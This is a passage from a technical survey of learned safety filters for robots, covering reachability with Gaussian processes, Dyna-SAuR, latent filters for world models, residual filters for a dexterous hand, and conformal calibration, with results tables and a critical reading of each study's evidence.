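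Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, applied this idea to reachability analysis. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate from scattered measurements, to predict the range of disturbances in each state. The filter computes its safe set from this range, which is usually narrower than the worst-case one.

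The prediction may be wrong, so the filter also compares each measured disturbance with the predicted range. If a measurement falls near or beyond the edge of the range, the filter no longer lets the safety value drop below its current level. Akametalu and colleagues proved that the system stays safe if the predictions hold everywhere on the edge of at least one of the smaller safe sets between this level and zero. They tested the method on a real quadrotor and a simulated pole on a cart. The quadrotor started with a controller that did nothing and could roughly follow its target path after about a minute.

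Five years later, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) replaced this check with a probability. The safe controller takes over if, given the latest data, the safety proof is too unlikely to still apply. A quadrotor with this framework learned to fly without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a single point. It also retreated safely from a strong disturbance introduced in mid-flight.

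Checking the whole proof requires a joint probability over many states, and numerical methods could handle only about 25 points efficiently. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* therefore also offers a faster check of only the current state. With this check, the safe controller will probably keep the safety value from falling at that moment, but the check doesn't guarantee what happens later.

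### Whether the data cover the boundary

A filter can't safely allow behaviour near the true limit unless it has data from there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that starts with a strict filter and loosens it as data come in, like the adaptive shields described earlier. It trains several neural networks to predict the machine's next state and treats any region where their predictions disagree as off-limits. The filtered agent collects data inside the region where the predictions agree, including near its edge. Training the networks on these data expands that region, so the next filter can allow more.

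The filter learns by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the learned model. In each state it draws a straight boundary through the range of possible actions and forbids everything on one side. For a machine with one motor, a filter output of 0.75 forbids 75% of the range. The filter earns a reward for each step without a failure or an uncertain prediction. Training also penalizes large outputs so that the filter forbids no more than necessary. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures, but the agent earned less reward.

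The experiment tested the method ten times on each of two tasks: moving a cart with a balanced pole to a goal at the edge of the permitted area, and making a two-legged robot walk. The method failed at least a hundred times less often than any other method tested. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run and had the highest return of the three safe methods. On the walking task, it matched the more successful of the other two. A similar method without a safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from the rule and how much from the filter.

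Data coverage probably explains part of the difference between the tasks. On the cart task, the familiar region expanded far beyond the initial data, and the return rose with it. On the walking robot task, where the state has 17 dimensions, the region grew less and the return levelled off early. Eisele and colleagues regard this slow expansion in high-dimensional problems as a limitation of their method.

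Missing data made FAITH less safe. During training, Zhang and colleagues sometimes let the fallback policy control the agent, so the data used to learn the safety value included recoveries from danger. Without this data, the share of safe runs on the simplest task fell from 100% to 84%, while the return hardly changed. The gaps led to violations because FAITH relies on its estimates even where it has little data. Dyna-SAuR avoids unfamiliar states, so missing data is more likely to reduce its performance.

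### Whether the filter can see the danger

A robot that works from camera images often uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The world model compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the *latent*. A filter that reads only the latent must make the same decision in any two situations with the same latent, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

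In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) devised a way to measure this problem. They group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
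| C | 10 | 9 |

The overlap is 40% because cells B and C both contain unsafe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse both cells to block all 10 unsafe actions, so it also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones. Cell B contains 30 of those safe actions and only one unsafe action. If the designer allowed that unsafe action through, the filter could open cell B, and the number of refused safe actions would fall from 40 to 10.

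This floor applies only to filters that make one decision per cell. A trained classifier can distinguish situations within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. It is more useful for comparing latents than for predicting how often a particular filter will refuse.

Mootz and colleagues tested three kinds of latent on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block sits in a random place and is visible only in the camera image. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The first latent came from an ordinary world model, the second from one also trained to predict safety, and the third from a separate network trained only on safety labels. The researchers set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, so any difference in refusals came from how well it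 separated safe actions from unsafe ones. The table also includes a filter given the exact positions of the ball and block.

| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in wall contact | Runs ending in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
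| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate safety network, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer contacts. The other two learned filters roughly halved the number of goals reached, mostly because they stopped the ball before it reached a goal. Every run ended at the first contact, so the equal goal counts don't show that the safety rule doesn't reduce performance.

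A further test shows that the ordinary world model's latent had not kept the block's position, even though the block was visible in the images. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter using the ordinary latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter using the separate safety network made both decisions correctly in 86% of pairs.

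Even with the right information, a filter can still refuse safe actions. The filter with exact positions refused more of them than the one using the separate safety network (26% against 16%), so its classifier must have made poorer use of its information. The agent still reached just as many goals with it, probably because the refusal rates were measured on random actions and a planner doesn't act at random. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

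### Gentler corrections for a robot hand

Designers can train a filter directly to make useful corrections instead of improving its estimate of what is safe. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, did this for a 16-joint robot hand that turns objects into requested positions. The safety rule is not to drop the object. They froze the trained task policy and added a *residual filter*, a second network that adds a correction to every command.

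For each step without a drop, the residual filter earns a reward of

1 / (1 + w × average squared correction),

and a drop ends the run. With w = 0.5, a correction of 20% of the action limit on every joint reduces the reward for that step by only 2%, whereas a drop forfeits all later rewards. A larger w keeps the filter closer to the task policy, and operators can change w without retraining.

Chuang and colleagues compared it with two filters based on learned safety values. One switches to a fallback policy when it predicts a drop, and the other makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition. The table shows simulated results for a rubber duck.

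| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | – |
| Residual filter, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Smallest correction, looser setting | 87.4% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| Smallest correction, stricter setting | 82.0% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Switch to fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% | 16.5% |

The residual filter reached the goal 9 percentage points more often than the strict smallest-correction filter at nearly the same drop rate, even though its corrections were almost as large. Chuang and colleagues suggest that drops are hard to predict because an object in a seemingly firm grip can slip after a barely visible movement. A filter that adjusts every command slightly does not have to predict when a drop will happen.

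This advantage may partly reflect a lucky training run. The researchers trained the residual filter three times for each object and deployed the version that reached the most goals. In a separate test of the filter's design, three runs with the same w reached an average of 80.4% of goals, about the same as the value-based filters, so the other runs must have been considerably worse than the one in the table.

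On the real hand, with motion capture tracking four objects, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts. Success fell from 95.2% to 91.5%, or from 75.6% to 67.2% when the goals required greater precision. The unfiltered hand gets more done if someone can pick up the dropped object, but the filtered hand does better if the first drop ends the job. It reached an average of 42.9 goals out of 50 before its first drop, compared with 31.8 without the filter.

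The filter was less useful in situations it had not trained for. In tasks such as picking up a duck and standing it upright, or screwing in a light bulb, the hand succeeded in 18 of 25 trials without the filter and 12 of 25 with it. The trials were few, and the researchers had set the filter to intervene less than in the main test. The filter also receives no information about the goal. When the arm swung around while the hand was spinning a bulb, the filter sometimes kept the bulb from falling by stopping the spin.

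### Whether the policy and the filter have adapted to each other

A task policy and a filter can be fitted to each other by training them together or by training the policy with a finished filter. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on the circle task from Safety Gymnasium. With the full method, which trains the two together, the agent's return was 19.2. When the task policy trained without the filter, the return fell to 9.0, so more than half of the performance was lost to mismatch. When they froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy with it, the return was 18.5 and every run was safe.

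The reverse can also work. The robot hand's task policy stayed frozen while the filter learned to correct it. In both successful arrangements, at least one component, the policy or the filter, had trained with the other. The evidence therefore supports requiring only this, which is a weaker condition than joint training.

A filter that has not adapted can do more harm than good. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated robots moving objects in water. In one task, the robot pushes a cube into a target area with a jet of water. In the other, it paddles two floating objects together. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

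| Filter | Moving a cube | Gathering two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Trained offline, then fixed | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Online | 80.2% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the filter must adapt online to the policy and the environment. However, the online filter also uses networks trained in advance, and its published algorithm never updates them. The filter checks the latest observation and recalculates the correction at every time step, so it can respond to unexpected changes in the water. The results are therefore better evidence for frequent feedback than for continual retraining.

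Li and colleagues count a run as safe if the objects reach the target area and stay there, so the table measures success at the task more than the avoidance of harm. The gathering percentages match 5, 3 and 7 successes in 11 runs, and if there were only 11 runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. The online filter also passes the original command whenever the correction would be too large. This protects against a poor model, but an absolute filter could not do it, because the situation may require a large correction.

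### What happens to the guarantee

A learned safety value is an estimate, so a filter that relies on it cannot rule out failures. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee, even though it kept the humanoid safe in 99.95% of walking trials. The learned value-based filter in the earlier Safety Gymnasium experiments also allowed some violations.

A verified fallback controller restores part of the guarantee. Mootz and colleagues prove that if the fallback can keep the system safe from the current state, then refusing an action is always safe. The system can then fail only if the filter wrongly accepts an action, and the fallback does not protect against that. By the time the filter detects the danger, the system may already have left the region from which the fallback can recover.

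*Conformal calibration* limits how often this happens. The designer collects actions known to be unsafe, has the filter score each one for danger, and sets the threshold low enough that the filter would refuse nearly all of them. If new unsafe actions come from the same distribution, the probability of accepting one is at most δ, a number the designer chooses. This bound holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier refuses more safe actions to meet it. The table shows the share of safe actions that two of the maze filters refused at different values of δ, and the minimum number of unsafe examples needed for calibration.

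| Accepted share of unsafe actions (δ) | Separate safety network | Exact positions | Unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5% | 4 |
| 5% | 11% | 16% | 19 |
| 2% | 16% | 26% | 49 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 50% | 199 |
| 0.2% | 28% | 60% | 499 |

The number of examples needed is 1/δ − 1, which goes to infinity as δ approaches zero, so no finite amount of calibration data can support an absolute guarantee. The limit δ applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so if a planner proposes 100 unsafe actions a day and δ is 2%, the filter may accept two of them. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so the limit may not hold for the actions a planner proposes, which they name as a problem for future work.

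Designers can keep the absolute guarantee if a separate check verifies every action before the machine executes it. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy as untrusted and has a supervisor check the actions it suggests. Oh and colleagues' filter applies the same principle by simulating its learned fallback before accepting any action. If the fallback is poorly trained, the filter refuses more actions, which reduces performance but not safety. Training the fallback better makes the filter less restrictive without weakening the guarantee, as long as the simulation is accurate.
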